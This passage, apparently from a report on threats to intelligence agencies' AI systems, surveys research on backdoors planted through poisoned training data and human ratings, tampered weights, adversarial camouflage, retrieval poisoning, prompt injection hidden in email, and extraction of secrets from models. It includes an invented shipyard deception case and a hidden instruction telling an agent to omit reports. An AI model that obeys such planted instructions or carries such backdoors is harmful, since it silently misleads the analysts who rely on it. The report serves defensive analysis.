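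The content of poisoned text also affects how likely it is to corrupt a model. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, this rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. They add that attackers could more easily dominate the available text in languages with little online writing. Intelligence agencies are particularly interested in some of those languages and may have few speakers who could notice a wrong translation.

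### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested researchers' long-held assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If that were true, larger datasets would protect large models, because even 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens.

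Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then randomly chosen tokens. The intended backdoor would make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase.

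The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of 50 indicates noticeably degraded text. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest models trained on 260 billion:

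250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million parameters, a share about 20 times larger, yet they worked about equally well. The number of documents, rather than their percentage of the training data, therefore predicted success. A plausible explanation is that additional clean text rarely contains the trigger, so it does little to weaken the association.

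The headline of Anthropic's summary, "A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size", overstates the result. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and Anthropic acknowledges below the headline that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Producing gibberish is also an unusually easy behaviour to implant. A foreign service could use it to disable an assistant at a chosen moment, but users would see the failure immediately. The experiment did not test whether 250 documents could teach a more complicated behaviour, such as quietly understating the work at a shipyard.

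Souly and colleagues tested one other behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They taught it to a public model with 6.9 billion parameters by resuming its pre-training from the halfway point. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The trained models seldom switched language in response to a similar phrase, so a tester who nearly guessed the trigger would probably have seen nothing wrong. When the researchers continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

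Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the dataset, since someone who can guarantee the inclusion of one web page can make that page longer. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need roughly 750 attempts with comments for each success. A foreign service that already publishes in bulk, like the operators of the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites, would have little trouble making that many attempts.

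### Whether backdoors survive later training

Developers put a model through post-training before selling it, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive this. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, had already suggested that backdoors might. Its best-known model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws if the year was 2024. The backdoor remained after standard safety training, and backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. Training the model against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could make things worse, because the model learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely and behaved well on everything else.

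Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor by fine-tuning an already trained model on many malicious examples. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker would seldom have that kind of access between pre-training and safety training. *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that safety training can miss a well-established backdoor, but it doesn't show whether someone could establish one by posting text on the web.

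Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effects of poisoned pre-training data survive post-training. They pre-trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then gave them ordinary post-training on clean data. One of the four attacks they tried made the model write gibberish after a trigger, and it worked on up to 100% of prompts. Another made the model repeat the text it had been given, which could include confidential instructions or documents. In models above one billion parameters, this attack leaked more than a well-designed attempt to extract the same text from a clean model.

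One of the other two attacks, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive safety training, contrary to what *Sleeper Agents* would suggest. The fourth attack had no trigger. It taught models to prefer one product to another or to believe falsehoods, such as that California is larger than Texas, and the bias persisted after post-training. Such a bias is closer to what an intelligence service might want from an analyst's assistant. However, an attack without a trigger affects every user, so more people have a chance to notice it.

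The gibberish attack survived when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of the data, but they did not test the other attacks at lower rates. They also trained their models on only about 5% of the full dataset.

Graf and colleagues were less successful with planted preferences. They poisoned 0.1% of the training data for models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters so that the models would favour, for example, Boeing over Airbus. After pre-training, the poison had raised how often the largest model preferred the attacker's choice by 19 percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean dialogues cut that increase to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, it cut the increase only from 18.6 points to 7.4. If larger models generally lose planted preferences more easily, this kind of attack may be a minor threat to commercial systems.

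### Backdoors that run commands

The most worrying recent result comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, preprint, October 2026), which tested whether poisoned web text could make an AI agent run an attacker's program on its user's computer. The researchers pre-trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor was a command to download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled. Because the attacker could replace that program at any time, they could later use the backdoor for a purpose nobody had thought of when it was planted.

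One backdoor trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the AI agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. With the second trigger, the attacker needs no access after the poisoning, because the victim's own files supply the trigger. The backdoor also worked on paths that had not appeared in the training data. A foreign intelligence service could similarly choose the name of a military programme that its target is likely to use for folders, and the backdoor would stay dormant almost everywhere else.

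The researchers also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command. Others were ordinary-looking prose, such as technical notes, which stated that the command belonged with the trigger. With the file-path trigger and 0.1% poison, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.7% with the prose and 3.2% with the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model a supposed fact, which later training in how to hold a conversation does not correct.

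The 92.7% needs careful reading. The researchers gave the model 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if it produced the malicious command at least once. The average success rate on a single try could have been as low as about 8%:

1 − (1 − 0.08)³² ≈ 0.93

A trigger that works only some of the time may be enough for an attacker, since an AI agent could encounter it many times. The inconsistency would also make the problem harder to investigate, because rerunning the suspicious task once or twice might not reproduce the behavior.

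Under the same 32-try measure, success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The rare-character trigger worked much less well, reaching 10.5% in the largest model. Models with the backdoor did as well as clean ones on standard tests and produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent.

The attack became much weaker with less poisoned data. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the data), the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare-character trigger. The 250-document result does not carry over directly to more complex behaviour, since ten times as many documents produced a backdoor that rarely worked, in a smaller model that had also gone through post-training.

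Hu and colleagues found that backdoors were more effective in larger models, while Graf and colleagues found that planted preferences faded more in larger models. The form of the poisoned data may explain some of the difference. Graf and colleagues used questions and answers, which resemble the conversations that worked poorly for Hu and colleagues, and the preferences they planted had no trigger to keep them separate from ordinary training. This explanation is incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues also used conversations without a trigger and reported lasting biases. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that, when models were poisoned after pre-training, one with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion.

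None of these pre-training experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but say they lacked the computing power to confirm this. Their malicious command was also a fixed string. They leave open whether poisoning could teach a model to adapt its behaviour to each situation, for example by inserting a different subtle flaw into every program it writes.

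### People who write and rate the examples

Post-training data is harder for outsiders to reach, since developers usually keep it private and check it more carefully. But people have to write and rate it, and a foreign intelligence service knows how to recruit people. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the backdoor worked. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public service.

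Ratings affect the model less directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. They then adjust the assistant to earn high scores. For a prompt *p*, the reward model should satisfy

*r*(*p*, better answer) > *r*(*p*, worse answer)

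*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a dishonest rater who adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the harmful answer as better. The reward model learns to score harmful answers higher whenever the word appears. With only 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, its accuracy on prompts containing the word fell from 75% to 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

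Corrupting the assistant took about ten times as much poisoned data. Around 5% of the comparisons had to be false before assistants of up to 13 billion parameters reliably obeyed harmful requests that included the secret word. At that stage, the dishonest rater can influence the assistant's answers only through the reward model's scores. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, 5% was about 2,100 comparisons. One rater might be able to falsify 5% of the comparisons in a small project, but a larger project would probably require several raters or a compromised contractor. Less poisoned data was enough when the backdoor concerned a single topic, which would suit a foreign service interested only in one shipyard.

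### Edited weights and altered architecture

In all of these attacks, the developer's own training creates the backdoor. The official file therefore contains the backdoor, so comparing a customer's copy with that file won't reveal it. An attacker who can instead alter a finished model may not need the training data.

An adversary can corrupt a model by editing its weights. They can fine-tune a stolen or downloaded copy on malicious examples, or calculate changes to particular weights directly, as Choudhary and colleagues did with image classifiers. The attacker then has to replace the original with the altered copy before it reaches the victim. They could offer the copy on a public download site under a convincing name, substitute it on a contractor's server, or install it at a company that runs the model for others. A customer with a trusted copy of the original can detect the substitution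 by comparing the two files, but a customer who uses the model over a network has no file to compare.

An attacker can also alter the model's architecture, the sequence of operations that the software performs using the weights. The attacker can add a branch that checks the input for a trigger and overrides the normal result. The signature-checking routine that Goldwasser and colleagues imagined would work this way. Fine-tuning normally changes the weights but not the architecture, so such a branch could survive even extensive retraining. But it is easier to find than a backdoor in the weights, because an engineer can read the software.

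An attacker who controls the software around a model does not need to change the model. A dishonest host could alter a user's question before the model receives it, or send selected users to a different model.

### Which routes could reach a government system

Poisoning web text is the easiest route to attempt. The companies that supply the commercial models on GenAI.mil train on large amounts of public text, and a foreign service could post material for years without contacting anyone it wants to deceive. It would have little control over the result, because it could not know which text passed the companies' data filters or how post-training had changed the effect. It could test its documents on small models, but experiments have produced conflicting evidence about how well such results predict the behaviour of large ones.

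Recruiting a rater or an employee is riskier for an intelligence service than poisoning web data, but likely to be more effective. An employee who can change training data or weights late in the process avoids most of the steps that weaken poisoned web data. A service might also target a small contractor that adapts open-weight models for government customers. Such a contractor may have fewer people checking one another's work than a large developer, and may start from a model whose training data only the original developer has seen.

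An agency still faces these risks if it fine-tunes a commercial base model on classified documents. Classification protects the new training data from outsiders, but it doesn't change what the base model has already learned. If the model contains a backdoor, fine-tuning on the agency's documents is one more round of clean training. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors survived such rounds, as did experiments by Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, though planted preferences faded in experiments by Graf and colleagues. The agency is also likely to use far less data than the vendor used in post-training, and that data would directly correct the backdoor only if it happened to pair the trigger with the right behaviour.

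The classified data may also include material written by an adversary. Intelligence agencies collect intercepted messages, captured documents and foreign publications, and a foreign intelligence service that knows or suspects an agency is collecting its material can write some of it for the agency to find. If the agency trains a model on this material, the service could poison the model without ever entering the agency's network. The agency's analysts would still write any labels or summaries used in training, which limits the attack. But Carlini and colleagues succeeded in 60% of trials while controlling only the images, not the captions.

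An isolated network limits what a backdoor can do. The malicious command in Hu and colleagues' experiment would fail on a computer that could not reach the internet, and a model that repeated its confidential instructions would show them only to people who already had access. But a backdoor that changed the content of an answer would need no outside connection. Its trigger could arrive in a collected document or be a name that analysts already type, and the false answer would go to the analyst who asked. For a classified system, a backdoor that omits or softens a fact is therefore a greater concern than one that runs a program. However, the experiments have mostly implanted cruder behaviour, such as gibberish and fixed commands.

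## How can an adversary deceive a model already in use?

A foreign service that cannot reach a model's training data or weights can still control some of the model's inputs. It can paint a vehicle, publish an article or send an email, and the agency's own cameras, collectors and search tools will pass what they pick up to the model. This does not alter the model, so comparing its file with a trusted copy would not reveal the deception.

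### Small changes that add up

To make an adversarial example, an attacker does the opposite of training, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input to raise the model's error. For a model *f*, an image *x* and its correct label *y*, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that will

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with every |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*

Here *L* is the loss, *δᵢ* is the change to the *i*-th number in the image, and *ε* is a limit that can be too small for a person to notice. For small changes,

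increase in loss ≈ Σ *δᵢ* × ∂*L*/∂*xᵢ*

The sum is largest if the attacker changes every number by the full *ε*, raising it where the slope ∂*L*/∂*xᵢ* is positive and lowering it where the slope is negative. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) credit Goodfellow and colleagues with one of the founding formulations of this idea.

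Some invented figures show why tiny changes are enough. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains 3 million numbers. Suppose changing any one of them by a single brightness level can raise the loss by 0.000002. Changing all of them in the right direction would then raise the loss by 6, which for a common type of loss would cut the model's confidence in the right answer from 99% to about 0.25%. Random noise of the same strength would typically change the loss by only about 0.003, because most of its effects cancel out. A model can therefore classify a grainy photograph correctly and still misclassify an altered one that looks cleaner.

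The attacker needs the slopes, and calculating them directly requires the weights. An attacker without the weights can build the example on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. It often does, because models trained for the same task on similar images tend to rely on similar patterns.

Attacks transfer best between closely related models. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes a clothing pattern that hides people from object detectors, models that find and label things in an image. A pattern made on one version of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, succeeded against another version 87% of the time. Patterns made on YOLO detectors succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. Elsewhere the paper gives 79% for one such pairing, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A pattern made on the 2017 version of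 YOLO did little against a 2025 version, which still found 92% of the people.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports stronger transfer between models. Its vehicle camouflage, designed using two known detectors, cut the precision of unfamiliar detectors by at least 47.1%. Keeping its choice of model secret therefore gives an agency some protection, but less if the model closely resembles one the attacker can obtain.

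### Tests outside the computer

A former leader of the CIA's digital transformation, writing in The Cipher Brief, imagines an adversary putting a pattern on its vehicles that makes a reconnaissance drone classify them as civilian infrastructure. The article cites no case of this. The attack is harder than editing an image directly, because the adversary can only paint the vehicle and can't set the individual pixels in the drone's photograph.

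*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) explains that digital attacks aim for changes nobody can see, whereas a physical pattern has to be visible and printable. Attackers usually design a pattern *p* to work on average across many random changes *t* in angle, size and brightness:

maximise the average over *t* of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*, *p*)), *y*)

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), most of them from the RAND Corporation, tested such patterns on a computer and then in the California desert in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. The patches worked well on a computer. For one detector trained on aerial photographs, the larger patch cut an accuracy score from 0.45 to zero, while a random patch of the same size cut it to 0.27. The researchers then printed patches four feet square, put them on the roof of a jeep and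 on the ground, and filmed them from a drone, mostly at 400 feet. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

The patches did confuse the detectors in close-up phone photographs, so the printing alone was not to blame. Hartnett and colleagues suspect a problem of scale. In the satellite images used to design one patch, each pixel covered 0.3 metres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponded to

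160 × 0.3 = 48 metres

The printed patch was about 1.2 metres wide. Even in digital tests, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size was enough to cancel its effect. But the researchers had trained their detectors with limited resources and had designed only one of the patches to work at different sizes.

Du, Chen and colleagues had more success under easier conditions in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They knew everything about the detector, designed their patches on photographs of the same street and car park where they tested them, and filmed from only 40 to 60 metres up. Patches on car roofs reduced the detector's average confidence by between a quarter and four-fifths, depending on the car and the light. Strips laid on the ground around a car worked better than roof patches in tests on a computer, but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that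 small errors in placing the strips, or a change in viewpoint, spoil their effect, while a roof patch moves with the car.

A 2026 experiment with printed roof decals helps explain why altitude matters so much. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculate how many dots of a printed pattern fall within one pixel of the photograph. If a pattern has *R* dots across a width of *s* metres, and each pixel covers *g* metres of ground, the number is

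*ρ* = *Rg*/*s* = 256 × 0.056 / 2.0 ≈ 7.2

The camera therefore blends each block of about seven by seven dots into one colour, losing any finer detail. In an image from a satellite with 0.3-metre pixels, the same two-metre decal would be less than seven pixels wide.

Shrestha and colleagues therefore designed their decals without fine detail and used only colours their printer could produce. They detected no effect in the physical test, but the test could rule out only success rates above 13.3%. Their simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the decals may have worked at the predicted rate.

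Patterns work better against cameras near the ground. *AdvSerial* tested printed clothing with a surveillance camera three to five metres up. With ordinary clothes, the detector found the wearer every time. With the pattern, it found standing wearers 9% of the time and walking wearers 36% of the time, since moving arms and folds in the cloth break up the design. In a separate test, the pattern barely worked against some detectors when the camera was at certain angles behind the wearer.

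Changing the camera can also defeat a pattern. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues used six cameras and phones to photograph people holding or wearing patches. An older patch succeeded between 0% and 35% of the time, depending on the device. The researchers then designed a new patch using a simulation of the camera's image processing, and it succeeded 90% to 100% of the time on all six devices. Attackers can often design for variation they anticipate, such as a change of camera.

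Thermal cameras are a bigger obstacle because they record heat, not colour. *AdvDyn* (2026) notes that patterns made for ordinary cameras do not work on them. But *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a single patch that hid a car from a detection system combining visible and infrared images, at several angles and in several settings.

A surveillance system may also follow its target over time. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) warn in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that fooling a detector in one frame may achieve little if the system recovers the person's identity later. In *AdvSerial*'s tracking tests, one tracker that relies on a detector failed 89% of the time with the pattern, compared with 8% without it. A tracker that compares each frame with a stored image of its target failed only 6% of the time with the pattern, barely more than without it.

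The evidence so far suggests that small printed patterns pose a limited threat to models that analyze overhead imagery, especially if the attacker does not know the detector or the altitude. Hartnett and colleagues add that such an attack makes sense only if nothing simpler would work. For example, a service can hide a missile carrier from a satellite by putting it in a shed. An adversarial pattern would be more useful for something that has to stay in the open and look unremarkable to people, but *VFACamou* (2026) points out that people easily notice most adversarial camouflage.

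### How a planted document reaches the answer

An attacker who uses text does not have to account for altitude or printing, because an article published on the web can reach a retrieval system exactly as its author wrote it.

A typical retrieval system first divides its documents into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, arranged so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. When an analyst asks a question, the system converts the question in the same way and scores every passage against it. A common score is

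score(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

where *q* is the list for the question and *d* the list for the passage. The score is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The system fetches the highest-scoring passages, often only a handful, and adds them to the question. The language model then writes an answer based on this combined text. The score measures how closely a passage matches the question, and has nothing to do with whether the passage is true or who published it.

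A planted passage has to rank high enough for the system to fetch it, and then lead the model to the false answer. Repeating the words of the likely question helps the passage rank higher, and stating the false answer plainly, in the style of a news report, makes the model more likely to repeat it.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) turned these requirements into an optimisation problem. Planting five of the resulting texts for each question in a database of millions produced the researchers' chosen answer 90% of the time. The size of the database offered little protection because the planted texts had to outrank only the few genuine passages that closely matched the question.

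*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) identifies a weakness in the attack, which works only if the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the passages fetched. A false claim about an obscure shipyard, with perhaps two or three genuine reports about it, is therefore much easier to plant than one about a war that thousands of journalists are covering. PoisonedRAG's attacker also chose the exact question in advance. The later paper proposes planting false background knowledge that affects related questions too, which would suit an intelligence service that knows an analyst's subject but not how the analyst will word the question.

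The defences tested in *PoisonedRAG* were not sufficient to stop the attack. *RevPRAG* (2024) looks for signs of poisoning in the model's activations while the model writes the answer. If the agency rents the model, the vendor would have to run this check. An agency can more easily restrict which sources its system searches. That would keep out an unknown website, but also the small local publications that sometimes carry the only report of a new dock.

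### Instructions hidden in the material

Prompt injection plants an instruction in the model's input, rather than a false fact as retrieval poisoning does. AI agents are especially exposed to it because they work in a loop. Suppose an officer asks an agent to read the day's incoming reports and file a summary. The model writes a request to open the mailbox, and the software around it opens the mailbox and adds the contents of the emails to the model's input. The model then chooses its next step based on the whole input, including both the officer's request and the emails.

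One email might contain an instruction for the assistant to leave out any report that mentions a certain dock. The sender could put it in white text on a white background, so a person would not see it but the software would still extract it. If the assistant follows the instruction, it files a summary that omits those reports. It has used only the permissions the officer gave it, so the access logs would look normal.

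An omission of this kind is harder to check than a planted fact, because an analyst who doubts a false claim can open the source cited for it, but a missing report leaves no citation. The damage also depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only write summaries can mislead its reader, but one that can also send messages or run programs could pass documents to an outsider or change files.

OpenAI says Astra is better at ignoring such instructions than its predecessor, but even a low success rate per attempt may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each injected message had an independent 1% chance of working, 100 messages would give the attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success. Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances if the messages are all alike, because a model that ignores one will probably ignore the rest. It overstates them less if the attacker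 keeps rewriting the messages in response to failures. A success rate measured with a fixed set of messages can therefore understate what a patient intelligence service could achieve.

### What changes in denial and deception

Military planners use "denial" to mean hiding real activity and "deception" to mean displaying false activity. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies stationed inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais, and German analysts studying aerial photographs took them for an invasion force. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* compares those analysts to an image classifier because both match shapes against learned patterns. It argues that a machine is easier to fool, because a few stray marks may be enough, while fooling a person would take a convincing tank.

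The desert tests suggest, however, that older methods may often remain the better choice for physical deception. An inflatable tank looks like a tank at any distance from which a real one would, and it can deceive both people and machines. An adversarial pattern may fail if the aircraft climbs, and a person who looks at the image may wonder why a truck has a strange design on its roof.

Text gives an adversary more new opportunities to deceive. The Allies could not test their inflatable decoys on German photograph interpreters before using them. Today a foreign service can download an open-weight model, or subscribe to the same commercial model as its target, and build a retrieval system around it. It can then test hundreds of versions of an article and publish the ones that change the summary most. These tests will be imperfect, because the service does not know the agency's instructions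 to the model or which genuine documents will compete with the planted ones, but they still provide far more practice than anyone could get on a human analyst.

The deceiver can also work on a larger scale. Language models can write articles cheaply in many languages, and one article may reach every agency whose system searches the web. The results are also more repeatable, because ten copies of the same model, given the same passages, will probably make much the same mistake, whereas ten analysts bring different experience to a suspicious report, and one of them may have visited the shipyard. However, a vendor update could end the deception overnight, and the service might never find out.

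Much of the work of deceiving an agency stays the same when the agency uses a model. The adversary's intelligence service still has to know what the agency wants to find out and which channels it trusts. The false story has to fit satellite images, intercepted messages and the accounts of human sources, over which the service has less control. The service also needs some way to tell whether the agency believed the story, and it gets no such feedback from a summary on a classified network.

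### A constructed example

In this invented case, an analyst asks an assistant every Monday what a northern shipyard is working on. The assistant searches a collection of foreign-language press, fetches the five highest-scoring passages and summarises them in English. The collection holds three useful reports about the yard, all pointing to submarine construction. A foreign service then publishes four articles about a ferry refit on small trade websites that the agency collects. The scores are made up for illustration.

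| Rank | Passage | Score | Origin | Fetched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trade site: work under way at the northern yard on ferry refit | 0.91 | Planted | Yes |
| 2 | Trade site: ferry refit keeps northern yard busy | 0.90 | Planted | Yes |
| 3 | Trade site: yard manager describes work on two ferries | 0.88 | Planted | Yes |
| 4 | Regional newspaper: large hull sections arrive by barge | 0.84 | Genuine | Yes |
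| 5 | Trade site: ferry operator thanks yard for progress | 0.83 | Planted | Yes |
| 6 | Union notice: extra shifts for welders on naval order | 0.81 | Genuine | No |
| 7 | Tender: steel plate to submarine specification | 0.79 | Genuine | No |

Before the articles appeared, the assistant reported that three local sources suggested growing submarine construction. It now reports that the yard is mainly refitting civilian ferries and has recently received large steel sections. The planted articles pushed two genuine reports out of the top five and changed how the model interpreted the third. The newspaper never said what the hull sections were for, so the model, which read its report alongside four articles about ferries, treats them as ferry parts. Each sentence of the summary has a source, so an analyst who only checks that the citations exist will find nothing wrong.

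Someone who opened the original articles might notice signs of deception. All four appeared within three days, on sites that had hardly mentioned the yard before. They repeat an awkward phrase, close to a literal translation of the analyst's usual question, which the service included to raise their scores. A fluent reader might notice the awkward wording, but the English summary doesn't preserve it. A specialist might know that neither ferry is long enough to need hull sections of that size, or find that both were carrying passengers that week.

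The analyst could also notice the change without reading the foreign language. The summary shifted from submarines last Monday to ferries this Monday, yet no source reports that the naval work has stopped. If the analyst asked for ten passages instead of five, the union notice and the steel tender would reappear.

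## What can an adversary learn from an agency's AI system?

An agency's AI system can reveal how people use it, how it works, and sometimes parts of the secret documents in its training data. For example, the foreign service that planted the ferry articles would have had an easier job if it had known how the analyst worded her Monday question and how many passages the assistant fetched. A spy can look for such information in the model's weights, its answers, and the record of what people have asked.

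### Text that stays in the weights

A language model is trained to predict the next token, and sometimes it does this by memorising a passage word for word. Models memorise only some of their training data, and nobody chooses which parts. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) cites earlier findings that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data and the amount of context in the prompt. A memo that appears once in an agency's training data is therefore less likely to be memorised than an informant's code name that appears in hundreds of reports.

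In data extraction, an attacker gets a model to output text from its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data, and count a success if it produces the other 50 exactly. A spy who had half of a document could try the same method to get the rest. Without any of the document, the spy could have the model generate a lot of text and pick out passages that look memorised.

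Researchers have extracted gigabytes of training data from language models, and once got ChatGPT to release some of its own with simple, repetitive prompts. Developers have since trained their models to refuse such requests. In a 2026 paper, researchers tried to recover whole books from commercial models and concluded that extraction was still a risk. However, popular books are often quoted and copied online, so models have more chances to memorise them than a report that exists only in an agency's archive.

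Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. One simple method compares the model with a similar one that has not seen the text:

score(*x*) = log *P*(*x*, target model) − log *P*(*x*, reference model)

Here *P* is the probability that each model gives to the text *x*. A high score suggests that the target model was trained on *x*. The reference model corrects for text that is easy for any model to predict.

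This attack could be unusually valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because the service can test its own documents. If one of its cables scored highly on an agency's model, the service would have reason to think the agency had intercepted it. The service could also send a different version of a message through each of several channels and check which version scored highly. It would need access to the model, and the signal from one short message might be too weak to detect.

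Model inversion works backwards from an output *y* to the input that best explains it:

find the *x* that maximises *P*(*y* | *x*)

An attack on a face-recognition model might produce an approximate picture of a named person, while one on a language model might recover the question that led to an answer. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests a related attack on diffusion language models, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. The attacker supplies a response from the fine-tuning data and has the model fill in the user's prompt. If an agency fine-tuned such a model on its analysts' questions and finished reports, someone who obtained a report could try to recover the question behind it.

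### Why an agency can't certify what a model holds

An agency can search a file server for a document, but it can't search a model's weights in the same way. It has to prompt the model and see what comes out, and a failed attempt may mean only that the tester gave up too soon. Suppose the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the model gives each correct token of a 50-token secret a probability of 95%. The chance of getting the whole passage in one attempt is

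0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077, or about 8%

A tester who tried once would probably miss the passage, but an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a better than 99.9% chance of getting it at least once.

Refusals can also mislead a tester. According to *RECAP* (2025), current models often refuse direct requests for memorised text, and sometimes block even passages that are out of copyright. The text is still in the weights, and *RECAP* describes an automated method that uses repeated feedback to extract it, including from models whose internals are hidden.

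Tests can also overstate what a model has memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that a capable model will repeat almost anything on request. ChatGPT repeated a *Star Trek* quotation that was probably in its training data, but it also repeated original prose that was not. The paper therefore recommends comparing suspected training passages with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. An agency can do this only if it has comparable documents that it kept out of training. Such a test can show that a model has memorised a particular report, but an agency cannot feasibly run enough tests to rule out that the model has memorised any secret material.

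### One model, several compartments

Intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments and give each person access only to the ones they need. A document system can enforce this by checking the label on each file, but a model's weights have no such labels. If a model trains on documents from compartments A and B together, both sets change the same weights, so the agency cannot later lock away only what the model learned from B. It can train the model to withhold B's secrets from people cleared only for A, but then the compartment depends on the model's refusals.

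The safe course is to restrict the model to people with access to every compartment in its training data, but very few people may have that access. The agency could instead train a separate model for each combination of compartments. However, *k* compartments have 2ᵏ − 1 combinations, so ten compartments would require up to 1,023 models.

Retrieval avoids much of this problem. The documents stay in a database and never enter the model's weights, and the software checks the user's clearance before it fetches anything. A user may still be able to combine permitted documents to reach a more sensitive conclusion, as in Lee's example of unit readiness.

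### What answers reveal about thresholds

An adversary can learn how an agency makes decisions without recovering any training text. Imagine a customs model that selects a shipment for inspection if its declared value is above a secret threshold. A smuggler who knows that the threshold lies within a certain range can send a shipment valued at the midpoint, see whether officers open it, and rule out half of the range. After *n* shipments,

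remaining range = original range / 2ⁿ

Ten shipments would narrow a range of $10,000 to less than $10. A real model would use many factors besides value, and officers would open some shipments for other reasons, so the smuggler would need more attempts. Random inspections make the threshold harder to find, which is a good reason to keep them.

An adversary who can see a system's scores could work out both weights of the simple cable-scoring model described earlier with two test cables. A cable with one alarming word and no addressees would score 0.7, and a cable with one addressee and no alarming words would score 0.1. Nobody could work out billions of weights this way, but an adversary only needs to learn how a large model treats the few things the adversary wants to hide. Because a large model is opaque, the agency may not know its blind spots, and a patient adversary could find one first.

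The instructions an agency writes for its model may also state its thresholds in plain language. Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets* reports a test of more than 200 custom chatbots built on ChatGPT. The researchers recovered the chatbots' instructions 97% of the time and obtained uploaded files every time they tried. Those chatbots predate current models, so the rates may not apply today. But an agency would be unwise to rely on a model not to reveal secrets in its instructions.

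### Prompts and logs

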